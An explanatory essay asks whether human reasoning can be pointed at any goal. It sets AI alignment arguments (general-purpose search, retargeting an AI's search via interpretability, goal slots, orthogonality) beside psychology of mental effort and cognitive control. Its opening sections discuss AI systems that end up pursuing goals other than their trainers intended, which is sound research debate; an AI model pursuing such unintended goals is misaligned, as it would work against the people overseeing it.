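# Does human reasoning work equally well for any goal? Mental effort, attention, interest and motivated reasoning

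## Can human reasoning be pointed at any goal?

Psychologists who study motivation ask how much the quality of a person's thinking depends on what that person wants. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where several well-known arguments assume an agent with a general ability to reason that could serve any goal. Scientists understand people better than any other reasoners, so studying people is a natural way to check whether minds tend to work like this.

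Suppose a keen birdwatcher tries two puzzles on separate evenings. In one, she uses ten years of sighting records to work out where a rare warbler will next turn up. In the other, she uses ten years of shipping records to work out when a late container of office chairs will reach port. The records have the same length and statistical pattern, and someone with no interest in birds or chairs finds the puzzles equally hard. Will the birdwatcher do equally well at both? She might give up on the shipping puzzle after twenty minutes. She might spend just as long on it but miss an odd entry that reveals the answer, even though she would notice such an entry at once in the warbler records. Or she might do equally well, at least if somebody paid her enough.

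Her *capacity* is the best she could do on a puzzle if she made full use of her abilities. Her *deployed competence* is how well she does with the motives she has that evening. There is a formal measure of the gap between them, her unused capacity, but a single low score on the chairs doesn't show how large that gap is.

### A search with a replaceable target

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that people will take on "pretty arbitrary goals" and work out how to meet them. He called this *general-purpose search*, a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. His example was a man called Benito, who over a couple of years had built the prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice,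 shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates.

Wentworth also described how he thinks they do it. Someone who needs groceries starts from the tightest constraint, a full calendar, and looks for a free slot, rather than running through complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. She prefers a slot late in the day because frozen food has to go straight home. She can choose the shop later, since there are a dozen of them. Little in this procedure is specific to groceries, so he expects such a search to be *retargetable*, meaning that the same machinery can pursue a new goal.

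The definition is loose. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, objected that it would include the standard matrix calculation for fitting a line to data, which solves a whole family of problems without proposing and weighing options. A process can also meet the definition while producing excellent plans for some goals and mediocre plans for others. The question about the birdwatcher is whether their reasoning is uneven in this way.

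This idea is often paired with a stronger one, the *goal-slot picture*, in which an agent has one replaceable goal and a separate reasoning ability that serves whatever goal is in the slot. The phrase comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was describing how some other writers talk about AI. They imagine a "goal-achieving engine" that is cleanly separable from the goal, so that changing the goal immediately puts the whole engine to work on the new one.

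In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, also from 2022, Wentworth set out a direct way to align trained AI systems if they fit the picture. With good enough interpretability tools, which read what goes on inside a trained network, engineers would find the system's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention. They would then find its internal search process and rewire it to take that concept as its target. The plan assumes that the system has such concepts in a recognisable form and that it runs a retargetable search. Where both assumptions hold, the plan removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a goal other than the one its trainers had in mind. Choosing the right target remains as hard as before, and Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

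The same idea underlies the fear that, if reasoning ability serves every goal equally well, a system could be very good at achieving something nobody wants.

### The argument over an adult human

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Wentworth's proposal by arguing that the systems people end up caring about probably won't contain a search of this kind, mainly because it would take too much computation. A system that can perform only 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then producing those candidates is most of the work, and changing the target of the final comparison doesn't change how they are produced.

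The two then argued about A*, an algorithm that finds routes using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance. Shah pointed out that A* heuristics are very specific to the setting and the goal, so changing the goal means changing the heuristic. Wentworth answered that there are general methods for making heuristics. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, straight-line distance is a usable estimate for any start and finish. He therefore thought that good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

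Shah then asked whether researchers who completely understood an adult's brain, and could edit it at will, could easily retarget that person's search. Shah expected that they could not. Wentworth expected "basically 'yes'", though he thought the result would be quite different from a human because it would chase its one target single-mindedly. He added that normal people do not use their search much. In his view, they mostly act from habit and stored answers, and when pressed they are unsure what to point the search at.

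Shah then asked what would happen to the part of a person that decides, from moment to moment, where the search should go. Wentworth replied that a search calls itself to solve subproblems, and that those inner calls have to stay free. He said that only the "outermost call", the goal that all the subproblems serve, would need replacing. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, but he still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search in a smaller role. He gave this as his reason for expecting trouble with a human too.

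Benito's list gives Wentworth's side limited support. Shipping books and calming the neighbours were subgoals of one job, and whatever Benito wanted from that job may have stayed the same throughout. The list is good evidence that people pick up new subgoals easily, but hardly any evidence that someone could replace a person's overall goal and keep the rest of the person working. Most people will struggle with an unfamiliar sum for ten minutes because a friend asked them to, but keeping at it for ten years, against everything else they care about, is very different. Nobody scored how well Benito did each task or compared the ones he enjoyed with the ones he didn't.

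Another participant in the thread questioned how well a retargeted system would perform. Stockfish, a chess engine, combines a search with many specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those shortcuts and its whole table of solved endgames would be useless. Such shortcuts tend to multiply speed, so a general method without them falls hopelessly behind. The commenter argued that people are lopsided in a similar way. They could in theory devote themselves to constructing large cubes of iron, but they find that much harder to optimise for than status. In reply, another commenter conceded most of this but argued that a retargeted system might pursue its new goal inefficiently and still do well enough. By then they disagreed only about how much competence is lost in the move from one goal to another.

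The iron cubes are a thought experiment, and several explanations fit it. People may care more about status, have practised it since childhood, get quicker feedback on it, or owe some of their skill to evolution. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* addresses only the status half, with the observation that the drive carried over remarkably well into technological civilisation, where people recognise and pursue status in money, technical skill, citation counts or military success. This fits the commenter's claim, and it also shows that the drive takes up new targets fairly easily, as long as they count as status.

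### Orthogonality, goal slots and obliqueness

The *orthogonality thesis* underlies the exchange. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distinguished two forms. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. In the strong form, creating such an agent is also no harder than computing its goal.

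Both forms are claims about possible minds, so neither predicts anything about people. A birdwatcher who reasons badly about office chairs doesn't rule out a possible mind that reasons brilliantly about them, so human evidence cannot refute orthogonality. It can help with the more modest and perhaps more useful question of what minds tend to be like when they have to learn with limited time and resources, although people are only one example, and an evolved one.

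Evidence of this sort bears on the goal-slot picture, which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticize directly in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that goal slots are inefficient because an agent ready for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case it needs it for another, and has to forgo shortcuts that work only for the present task. They add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules.

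Belrose and Pope also doubt that an observer could learn much from an explicit inner goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to end in a malpractice suit. The chosen plan depends heavily on which plans the language model proposes. If it proposes more and more of them, the second program may pick one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Shah made much the same point about where candidate plans come from.

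Applied to people, the argument that complete flexibility takes a lot of resources predicts that they will reason well where they have had long training and poorly elsewhere. But the argument was about neural networks, and it doesn't rule out a fair amount of flexibility. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Wentworth's account of search, argued that there is also pressure towards generality, because agents keep facing problems whose answers they cannot have memorised, and generality helps them survive when failure is fatal.

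Jessica Taylor, another writer on AI alignment, takes a position between independence and convergence. Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without driving all agents towards the same ones, and that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. One argument Taylor gives is that people state what they want in terms of what they think exists, so when they learn they were wrong about the world, their old wants no longer have an obvious meaning. Taylor also argues that human brains look too messy for a clean division, since language and reflection influence what people value.

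This predicts that someone who learns a great deal will come to want somewhat different things, and that brain researchers will find no component that only stores goals. Most experiments on human motivation test the reverse effect by varying what people want and measuring how well they think, so even a strong result would support obliqueness only indirectly.

### Amount, direction and accumulation

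Many of those experiments concern *cognitive control*, the processes that keep thought and action on a task despite habit and distraction. The classic example is the Stroop task, which the psychologist John Ridley Stroop described in 1935. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but literate adults read the word without meaning to and think of the wrong answer. They respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match.

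Wentworth and Shah could each have cited this as evidence. People can override a habit of decades to follow an instruction they received seconds earlier, and they get most of the answers right. But the habit still operates and slows them down, even though it is irrelevant to their goal.

Motivation can affect people's competence by changing how much effort they spend, where their attention and reasoning go, and what skills they build over years. Each effect provides a different test of the idea that human reasoning can be pointed at any goal.

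Differences in the amount of effort are the easiest for a defender of the picture to explain away. *Mental effort*, the exertion of cognitive control, usually feels unpleasant, and in one influential model, the expected value of control, people exert only as much as the expected benefit justifies. If the birdwatcher drops the chairs after twenty minutes, the defender can reply that her goal was a pleasant evening, which she pursued competently. That reply would excuse any failure, so a fair test needs independent evidence of what she is trying to do, which paying her could provide. If a large enough payment raises her score on the chairs to the level of her score on the warblers, she had the capacity all along and could use it for either goal, as the picture requires. A gap that remained however much she was paid, while she was plainly trying, would count against the picture.

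People who have sincerely taken up a new goal offer a good test of whether human reasoning can be pointed at any goal. If it can, their attention should follow the new goal, and old rewards should no longer affect it. People who want the truth should also test welcome and unwelcome conclusions with equal care. The view would be weaker if people kept looking at objects that once brought a reward even when looking at them does harm, or if people who wanted to be accurate still tested the answer they hoped for less strictly. The Stroop task shows that practice alone can also interfere with a goal, so experimenters have to separate the effect of past reward from the effect of past repetition.

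The knowledge people build up through an interest affects how well they can reason about it. Ten years of birdwatching have taught a birdwatcher which records to distrust and which weather brings migrants down, and none of that would help her if she took up container shipping tomorrow, however keen she was. The goal-slot picture would gain support if skills transferred easily between fields, or if early interests had little bearing on what adults know and can do once researchers control for general ability. Evidence that interests steer learning for decades would weaken it. A defender could reply that knowledge is separate from the ability to search for solutions, and that she could learn shipping just as thoroughly in another ten years. That may be true, but it gives up the claim that reasoning can be put to work on a new goal immediately.

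## The expected value of control: a model of how much effort a task gets

The birdwatcher who drops the shipping puzzle after twenty minutes may have felt that another hour of thinking wouldn't be worth it. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, turned this everyday explanation into a formal model. They proposed that the brain weighs the likely benefit of concentrating on a task against the effort it takes, and that this comparison determines both which task a person works on and how hard. If they are right, someone can sincerely adopt a goal and still put only moderate effort into it.

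### Which task, and how hard

The model builds on an earlier computer simulation of the Stroop task, in which one pathway leads from the printed word to the spoken answer and another from the ink colour. The word pathway has much stronger connections, so it determines the answer by default. A separate unit represents the instruction to name the colour. Activating this unit strengthens the colour pathway, and if the unit is active enough, the simulation gives the right answer. If it is only weakly active, the two answers compete, and the conflict between them is a sign that the task needs more control.

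Shenhav and colleagues call the activity of such a unit a *control signal*. The signal has an *identity*, which is the process it acts on (here, naming colours), and an *intensity*, which is how strongly it acts. They define the expected value of control (EVC) for a signal as follows:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state covers the person's surroundings and condition, including how hard the task is. The EVC is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome, such as a right answer or a mistake, by its probability, adding up the results, and subtracting the cost of the signal. This cost rises with the signal's intensity. The model assumes the cost without explaining it, and Otto (2026) notes that neuroscientists still have no agreed explanation of where it comes from.

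The value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (highest EVC available after that outcome)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. This is why a student may find a dull exercise worth the effort if it will help in next month's exam. The brain selects the signal with the highest EVC and keeps it going until something changes, for example when mistakes pile up or a better opportunity appears.

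### A worked example

Suppose somebody answers questions with two options each and earns a reward R for every correct answer. With no effort she guesses and gets half of them right. Effort at intensity u raises her accuracy to 1 − 0.5e^(−u), which climbs quickly at first and then flattens out as it approaches 100%. Each unit of intensity costs her k, so

EVC(u) = R(1 − 0.5e^(−u)) − ku

She should keep increasing her effort until a little more would add as much cost as expected reward. A small increase in u adds expected reward at the rate 0.5Re^(−u) and cost at the rate k. These rates are equal when u = ln(R/2k), which gives her an accuracy of 1 − k/R. If R is less than 2k, even the first bit of effort adds more cost than expected reward, so she guesses.

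Let k be 1. A reward of 2 then gives an accuracy of 50%, a reward of 4 gives 75%, a reward of 20 gives 95%, and a reward of 100 gives 99%. She uses the same mental abilities throughout and could always get close to 100%, so only the reward differs. At a reward of 4, she has little reason to try harder. She earns an average of 3 per question, and subtracting 0.69 for effort leaves 2.31, compared with 2 for guessing.

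Effort also depends on *efficacy*, which is how much her performance affects the payoff. Suppose that on half of the questions, chosen at random after she answers, a lottery with fixed odds decides whether she receives the reward. The reward is still 20, but effort now earns her only half as much. If q is the share of questions on which her answer counts, her best intensity is ln(qR/2k) and her accuracy is 1 − k/(qR). At q = 0.5 her accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. At q = 0.1 she stops trying. Similarly, people can care a great deal about tomorrow's weather but put no effort into improving it, because their effort would not change it.

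Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested this part of the theory. Their participants exerted more control when the reward was larger, and also when control made more difference to what they earned (its efficacy). Reward and efficacy had separate effects on brain activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp.

Difficulty affects effort differently from low efficacy. If each unit of effort improves accuracy half as fast, she should work harder, but she still ends up less accurate. If effort improves accuracy only a tenth as fast, she should give up. The table shows these cases, all with k = 1.

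| Situation | Best intensity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Reward of 4 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Reward of 20 | 2.30 | 95% |
| Reward of 20, answer counts half the time | 1.61 | 90% |
| Reward of 20, answer counts a tenth of the time | 0 | 50% |
| Reward of 20, effort works half as well | 3.22 | 90% |
| Reward of 20, effort works a tenth as well | 0 | 50% |

Several of these rows could explain the birdwatcher's twenty minutes. She might not care about the container, she might think nobody will use her answer, or she might find shipping records so hard to read that more work would hardly help.

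### The dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex

Shenhav and colleagues devised the model to explain what the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, does. The dACC becomes active in a puzzling variety of experiments, including ones on pain, mistakes, conflict and reward. They proposed that it estimates the EVC of the available control signals and selects one, which the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, then carries out.

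On this account, dACC activity should rise with the stakes and difficulty of a task, and it did in one experiment with a letter-sorting task. Before surgery on the dACC, patients responded faster to a conflicting stimulus if the previous one had also contained a conflict, as people usually do. After surgery, they no longer made this adjustment, which suggests that the region helps to set the level of control.

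One group has instead proposed that the dACC tracks the value of leaving the current activity for another, as when an animal leaves a patch of food that is running out. Shenhav (2016) replied that experiments on this idea usually fail to separate that value from the difficulty of the choice. As the patch runs out, leaving gets more attractive and the choice gets harder, until the two options are equally good. After that, leaving keeps getting more attractive, but the choice gets easier. In two experiments that included these easier choices, dACC activity rose and then fell with the difficulty of the choice.

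The main rival account is that the dACC monitors performance by comparing what happens with what the person expected. In 2020, Eliana Vassena and two colleagues published an experiment on fast choices in which a model of this kind predicted dACC activity better than their version of EVC did. But Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, point out that dACC activity in a memory experiment rose with the number of words people had to remember, even though the harder trials were no more surprising. They conclude that neither account covers all the results and offer a combined model that uses surprise to learn how much control to apply. With settings carried over from earlier work, this model reproduced the pattern of brain activity in three kinds of task.

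The dispute is mostly about where in the brain the calculation happens. People could weigh effort against reward as the equation describes even if the dACC did something else.

### Learning when effort pays

Calculating the EVC takes time, and people often have less than a second to stop a habitual response. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, therefore proposed that people learn from experience roughly what control is worth in different situations. For a single control signal, a simplified version of their formula is

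learned value = w₀ + Σ aᵢfᵢ + bu + Σ cᵢfᵢu − cost(u) − d × response time

Each f is a feature of the situation, such as the colour of a stimulus or being in a conference room, and the other letters are weights that the person learns. The weights cᵢ matter most here, because they measure how much each feature increases the benefit of effort. After each attempt, the model adjusts the weights to fit the result. It also varies its choices somewhat, since a person who never tried hard at a task would never learn that trying hard is worthwhile.

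Lieder and colleagues compared the model with the results of five experiments. One was on visual attention, and four were on the Stroop task and the similar flanker task, in which people report a central item and ignore its neighbours. The model predicted how people's use of control changed with experience, and it fitted the results better than two simpler models. One of these uses reward to learn which control signal goes with each stimulus, and the other repeats a control signal if it worked last time and switches if it didn't.

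Because the weights belong to features, they also apply to things a person has never seen. If concentrating has been rewarded whenever words appeared in yellow, a new yellow word should get extra effort from the start. Similarly, the birdwatcher should begin by working hard on the shipping records if they look like her own tables of dates and places. If they look like office paperwork, which she has never been rewarded for reading closely, she should begin by skimming, even if careful reading would now win her a prize. The announcement of the prize is also a feature, so it will increase her effort if such announcements have been reliable in the past.

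The model therefore predicts that effort carries over between situations that look alike, even if the goals differ, and that effort on a new goal may take time to reach the right level. The experiments showed transfer to new stimuli within familiar laboratory tasks, a much smaller change than going from birds to containers. Lieder and colleagues note that it has been hard to train cognitive control in ways that benefit people outside the tasks they practise.

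### Two models in which the cost comes from habit

In EVC, the cost of control depends on its intensity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, link this cost to habit. They started from a problem in planning: in a maze, the value of turning left now depends on which way you will turn at every later junction, so a new destination seems to require working out every turn again. Rohin Shah similarly objected that general-purpose search would take too much computation.

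Piray and Daw's solution is a *default policy*, a set of probabilities for what the person would do without any particular goal. Their model subtracts a cost for departing from it:

net value = expected reward − KL(chosen policy ‖ default policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. This cost makes planning much simpler. The brain can store a single map of how close each situation is to every other under the default policy, and use it to plan for any goal. Piray and Daw tested this on simulated problems with seven two-way choices in a row, where the aim was to find the path with the lowest total cost. The model's paths came close to that minimum.

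They illustrate the cost with a choice between options A and B, where the default is to pick each half of the time. When A is worth one unit more than B, the best policy is to pick A 73% of the time. Always picking A would earn a full unit but lose 0.69 for departing from the default, leaving 0.31, while picking it 73% of the time leaves 0.62. If habit instead favours B nine times out of ten, the best policy picks A only 23% of the time, even though the person values A as much as before.

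Linear reinforcement learning supports the goal-slot picture more than any other model in this section. Its store of knowledge stays the same when the goal changes, and it shows that planning for new goals need not take an impossible amount of computation. But its plans still lean towards habit, so it performs better on goals that call for familiar actions. Simulations of the model planning for new goals show that a brain could work this way, but they don't establish whether human brains do.

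*Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (Maramotti, Parr and colleagues, 2026) also measures effort by the distance from habit. Active inference is a framework in which the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to bring about the results it prefers. The paper's model of the Stroop task has one number for how much a person wants to do well and another for how strong the habit of reading is. In simulations, a strong habit produced quick, wrong answers when motivation was low but did little harm when motivation was high.

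They then asked 20 volunteers to do 384 trials each, alternating between runs "with maximum exertion" and runs "as relaxed as possible". The correct answers were the same in both. The experiment compares four explanations of what people do when they try harder: they want success more, they suppress the habit, they do both, or they do neither. EVC treats trying harder as choosing a higher intensity and doesn't address which explanation is right. An earlier brain-imaging study had found that the same instruction changed people's behaviour and brain activity. People can evidently vary their effort on request while the task stays the same, although the request to relax is arguably a new goal.

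All three models make similar predictions about the Stroop task, where the difficult response is also the unfamiliar one. A better comparison would use an everyday task that still demands concentration, such as proofreading. The two habit models predict that an experienced proofreader will find the work easy, because it is what she would do anyway. Under EVC, it could remain effortful for as long as it needs intense control.

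### Telling cost apart from ability and desire

People respond faster and more accurately in the Stroop task when the rewards are higher, as EVC predicts. Finding out why one person does worse than another is much harder. In the worked example, let v be how much a person values each unit of reward and s be how quickly effort improves her accuracy. Her accuracy at the best intensity is then 1 − k/(svR). Since k, s and v affect her score only through k/(sv), we can't tell from scores alone which of the three makes her do worse than someone else.

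Three people each differ in one way from the original person, for whom k, s and v were all 1. Ann finds effort twice as unpleasant, Ben cares half as much about the reward, and Cara gets half as much out of each unit of effort. All three score 90% when the reward is 20, and their scores also match at every other reward. An independent measure of effort would distinguish Cara from the other two, because she works twice as hard at that reward, but it would not distinguish Ann from Ben.

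In *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018) used simulated people, whose true costs they knew, to test a method for estimating the cost of control. At the best intensity of control, the cost of a little more effort equals the reward it would bring, so a researcher can in principle reconstruct the whole cost curve by varying the reward and watching how accuracy changes. The method worked almost perfectly when they gave it the correct values for everything else, including each person's ability and sensitivity to reward.

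The estimates could be badly wrong when those values were incorrect. In a test with two simulated people, wrong assumptions about ability or reward sensitivity could make the person with the lower cost of control appear to have the higher one. In another test, 100 simulated people did two tasks, and their true costs on one were unrelated to their true costs on the other. If people who were practised at the first task also tended to be practised at the second, the estimated costs were correlated anyway. This false correlation grew by about 0.47 as the correlation between their abilities on the two tasks rose from zero to one. A researcher could easily mistake it for evidence of a general dislike of mental effort.

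The simulated scores contained no random noise, so real data would probably be harder to interpret. Musslick and colleagues recommend measuring people's sensitivity to reward separately and training them until they are about equally practised.

A more basic problem is that if researchers can set the cost freely, no single score can contradict the model. In the worked example, any accuracy between 50% and 100% is optimal for some cost, given by k = R(1 − accuracy), so someone who scores 60% for a reward of 10 must have a cost of 4. A fair test has to estimate the cost at one reward and predict the score at another. A cost of 4 predicts a score of 80% when the reward is 20. If she scored 70%, a defender could say that the cost rises more steeply at high intensities. But whatever its shape, a fixed cost curve doesn't allow accuracy to fall when the reward for a correct answer goes up. A fall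 would count against the model, unless the larger reward had also changed the person's state, for example by making her anxious.

The 2020 experiment that seemed to favour surprise over EVC had a similar problem. Its 22 participants learned what each symbol was worth, then had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of symbols. The original analysis suggested that people settled for less evidence when the choice was hard, as if pushing themselves to beat the deadline. Vassena's team took this as a sign of control and based their version of EVC on it.

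In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalysed the choices, allowing for the possibility that people need less evidence as a deadline approaches, on easy and hard choices alike. The effect then disappeared and, if anything, reversed. They also simulated a decision process in which the values of the options never changed how much evidence was needed, and the original kind of analysis still produced apparent signs of control. This undermines the experiment as a test of EVC, but it is not evidence that EVC is correct. The reanalysis covers one small dataset and leaves out the brain scans, and Shenhav helped create the theory it defends.

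### Where the goal fits in

The EVC equation represents a person's goal through the value she places on outcomes. The goal is replaceable, because if she starts to value different outcomes, the same procedure can select a task and an effort level to suit them. But in this model, adopting a goal isn't enough to bring full effort. Effort also depends on the cost the equation assigns to control, how much difference she thinks control will make, and what she has learned from similar situations.

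The claim that the birdwatcher only wanted a pleasant evening fits the model, which subtracts her dislike of effort from the reward and treats her as maximising the result. On that reading, though, giving someone a new aim changes only part of what they maximise. Their dislike of effort remains and keeps limiting how well they pursue the new aim.

Effort costs alone do not make a mind better suited to some goals than to others. In the worked example, a large enough reward brings accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, whatever the questions are about. So if no payment could close the gap between the birdwatcher's two scores, effort costs would explain that gap poorly.

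## Why mental effort is costly: three explanations and the bodily measurements

The expected value of control model subtracts a cost for mental effort without explaining why there should be one. A runner tires because her muscles run short of oxygen, but it is much less clear what runs short when somebody reads shipping records. People dislike such work all the same. Psychologists often study it with the *N-back task*, in which letters appear on a screen one at a time and the participant says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back she only has to remember the last letter. In the 3-back she has to keep three letters in order and update the list every time. People rate the higher levels as more effortful, and they will give up money or even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest ones, as Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report in their review *Why is cognitive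 effort experienced as costly?*

Researchers have tried to explain the cost of mental effort by interference between tasks, by the value of whatever else the person could be doing, and by the chemistry of the brain. Which explanation is right matters for the goal-slot picture, because the cost could come with all demanding work or depend on what else the person wants.

### Interference between tasks

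Suppose a woman sees a word in coloured ink. She can say the colour, say the word, press a key for the colour or press a key for the word. She can't say two things at once, but she should be able to say the colour while pressing a key for the word, since the two tasks use different features of the stimulus and different parts of the body.

Whether she can do both tasks at once depends on the connections between input and output. If her brain has a separate pathway for each of the four tasks, she can. But suppose it has one internal representation of the colour and one of the word, each connected to both speech and hand. She can name the colour correctly by activating the colour representation and preparing to speak. If she starts the key task as well, she also activates the word representation and prepares her hand. The colour and the word then both influence what she says and which key she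 presses, so the tasks interfere with each other even though they share no input or output.

The difference grows with the number of tasks. Ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response make 100 possible tasks. With separate pathways she could do up to ten at once, but with fully shared representations she could do only one. On this view, the job of cognitive control is to prevent such collisions by limiting how many tasks run at once.

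Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, ask why a brain would use shared representations if they cause this trouble. They draw on machine learning, where engineers want networks to share representations because this speeds up learning and helps with new tasks. For example, if a woman who has learned to tell colours apart in order to name them is then asked to press a different key for each colour, she only has to learn which key goes with which colour. Artificial networks also tend to develop shared representations by themselves when their tasks have a common structure.

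As a made-up example, suppose shared representations take 100 hours to learn and then earn her one point an hour, while separate pathways take 300 hours and then earn her two, because she can do two tasks at once. After 400 hours she would have 300 points with shared representations and 200 with separate pathways. The separate pathways would catch up at 500 hours. If she won't need the tasks for that long, she is better off learning quickly and doing one thing at a time.

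Human behaviour fits this reasonably well. According to Otto and colleagues, people can do two demanding tasks at once only after extreme amounts of practice, and even then mostly when the tasks use different senses and different kinds of response. People also avoid switching between rules that apply to the same stimuli, where the overlap is large. In one experiment, participants named the wage they would want for slightly different versions of the N-back. Resisting distracting letters was one of the parts of the task for which they wanted more pay.

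But interference explains why mental effort is limited better than why it is costly. Someone doing only the 3-back has no second task to interfere with it, yet she still dislikes it. Parts of the task, such as storing, comparing and reordering letters, may interfere with one another, but that would explain her mistakes, not why she would pay to avoid a task she can do. Otto and colleagues suggest that the 3-back is costly because it leaves less room for mind-wandering, which people enjoy.

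### The value of doing something else

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that opportunity cost fully explains why mental effort feels costly. Working memory and similar processes can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them for one task has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative given up. The feeling of effort is how people experience the brain's comparison of the present task's costs and benefits, and it prompts them to put less into that task. This explanation doesn't require any mental resource to run out. It predicts that reading the shipping records should feel harder on an evening when the birdwatcher could be planning a trip to the marsh.

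The N-back causes a difficulty here too. If her best alternative is daydreaming, it is just as pleasant during the 2-back as during the 3-back, so both should feel equally effortful. According to *Feeling the force*, Kurzban and colleagues assume that people can divide these processes, so that an easy task leaves more of them free for daydreaming than a hard one does. If daydreaming is worth 10 and the 2-back displaces half of it, the opportunity cost is 5, while a 3-back that displaces nine-tenths has an opportunity cost of 9. This explanation works, but it would work for almost any pattern of results, because nobody has measured the fractions independently. Otto and colleagues similarly object that the definition of opportunity cost is too loose.

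Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick replied to Kurzban and colleagues in *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013). They welcomed the shift to explaining effort by value instead of mental fuel, but thought it simpler to say that exerting control has a subjective cost of its own. On their view, the 3-back feels worse than the 2-back because it takes more control, whatever else the person might be doing. This fits the ratings without assumptions about daydreaming, but it doesn't explain why control should be unpleasant, which was the original puzzle. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with *flow*, the state of complete absorption in a task, in which people seem to use plenty of control without feeling much effort.

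An experiment could separate the two views by keeping the task the same while changing the alternatives. If a better alternative makes the same 3-back task feel harder, Kurzban and colleagues are at least partly right. Otto and colleagues cite several recent studies in which opportunity costs, defined in various ways, explained some but not all of the variation in people's effort, fatigue and boredom, so an intrinsic cost may also play a part.

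Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, object to any account on which the feeling of effort measures a cost. They imagine somebody reading a difficult book for a book club. Reading is worth 10 to her and watching television is worth 5, and at first the reading takes effort. Then the book gets good, the value of reading rises to 15, and the effort disappears. Television is still worth 5, so the effort must have depended on how the two values compare. But cycling up a steep hill to a party is still an effort even if the party's value rises from 10 to 1,000 because Beyoncé has arrived. Here the cost seems to be absolute, so no single definition of cost covers both cases.

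Someone who only wants to explain mental effort can accept this, since the hill is mainly a case of physical effort, which may need a separate explanation. Holton and Holton's other objection is harder to answer. A child gives something up whether she stops watching television to do her homework or stops her homework to watch television, but only the homework feels like an effort. Anyone who explains effort by cost has to specify which costs people feel as effort, and Holton and Holton think that this part would provide all the real explanation.

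Holton and Holton suggest that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as pain, boredom or frustration. Someone who has spent two fruitless hours on a faulty laptop stops feeling effort when she shuts it, even though she is still frustrated, because she is no longer resisting the frustration. They also argue that resisting a habit needn't feel effortful. For example, a person on her way to a bar who starts walking home out of habit can easily change course when a colleague points out the mistake. This seems to conflict with models in which the cost of control is the distance from habit. But those models are about what people do, and a cost could change people's choices without their feeling it.

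### Blood sugar and the brain's energy budget

For some years the best-known explanation was that self-control uses up glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. In a typical experiment, participants did two self-control tasks in a row. They did worse on the second if the first had been demanding enough, and a glucose drink removed the difference. The idea was plausible because low blood sugar does impair thinking. When blood sugar falls far enough, people get worse at the Stroop task and mental arithmetic, but usually not at simple finger tapping.

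Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, describe problems with the idea that people do badly on demanding tasks because they run short of blood sugar. The drops in blood sugar that researchers measured during these tasks were much too small to affect performance. Later analyses also cast doubt on the strength of the original results. And a shortage of blood sugar doesn't easily explain why the promise of a larger reward improves performance.

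Hard thinking uses little extra energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, but most of that goes on upkeep and on activity unrelated to the current task. In *The metabolic costs of cognition*, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. Since the brain runs on roughly 17 watts, this is less than one watt, or about three-quarters of a kilocalorie an hour. Most of the change in brain activity and energy use comes when a person goes from resting to doing an easy task, and making the task harder adds little. Total energy use therefore doesn't explain well why the cost of effort keeps rising from the 1-back to the 3-back.

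Even if the total is small, there could still be a shortage in one place. Christie and Schrater point to glycogen, a form of glucose that support cells called astrocytes store in small amounts. In one experiment, mouse optic nerves with no glucose supply kept responding for up to 20 minutes while they used up this store. Glycogen levels also fell during activity when there was plenty of glucose. Christie and Schrater modelled a brain that rations its glycogen, holding back now to do well later. Their model allows for both fatigue and the effect of rewards, and it doesn't require effort to be unpleasant in itself. But most of the evidence on glycogen comes from rodents, and they offer the model only as a rough guide.

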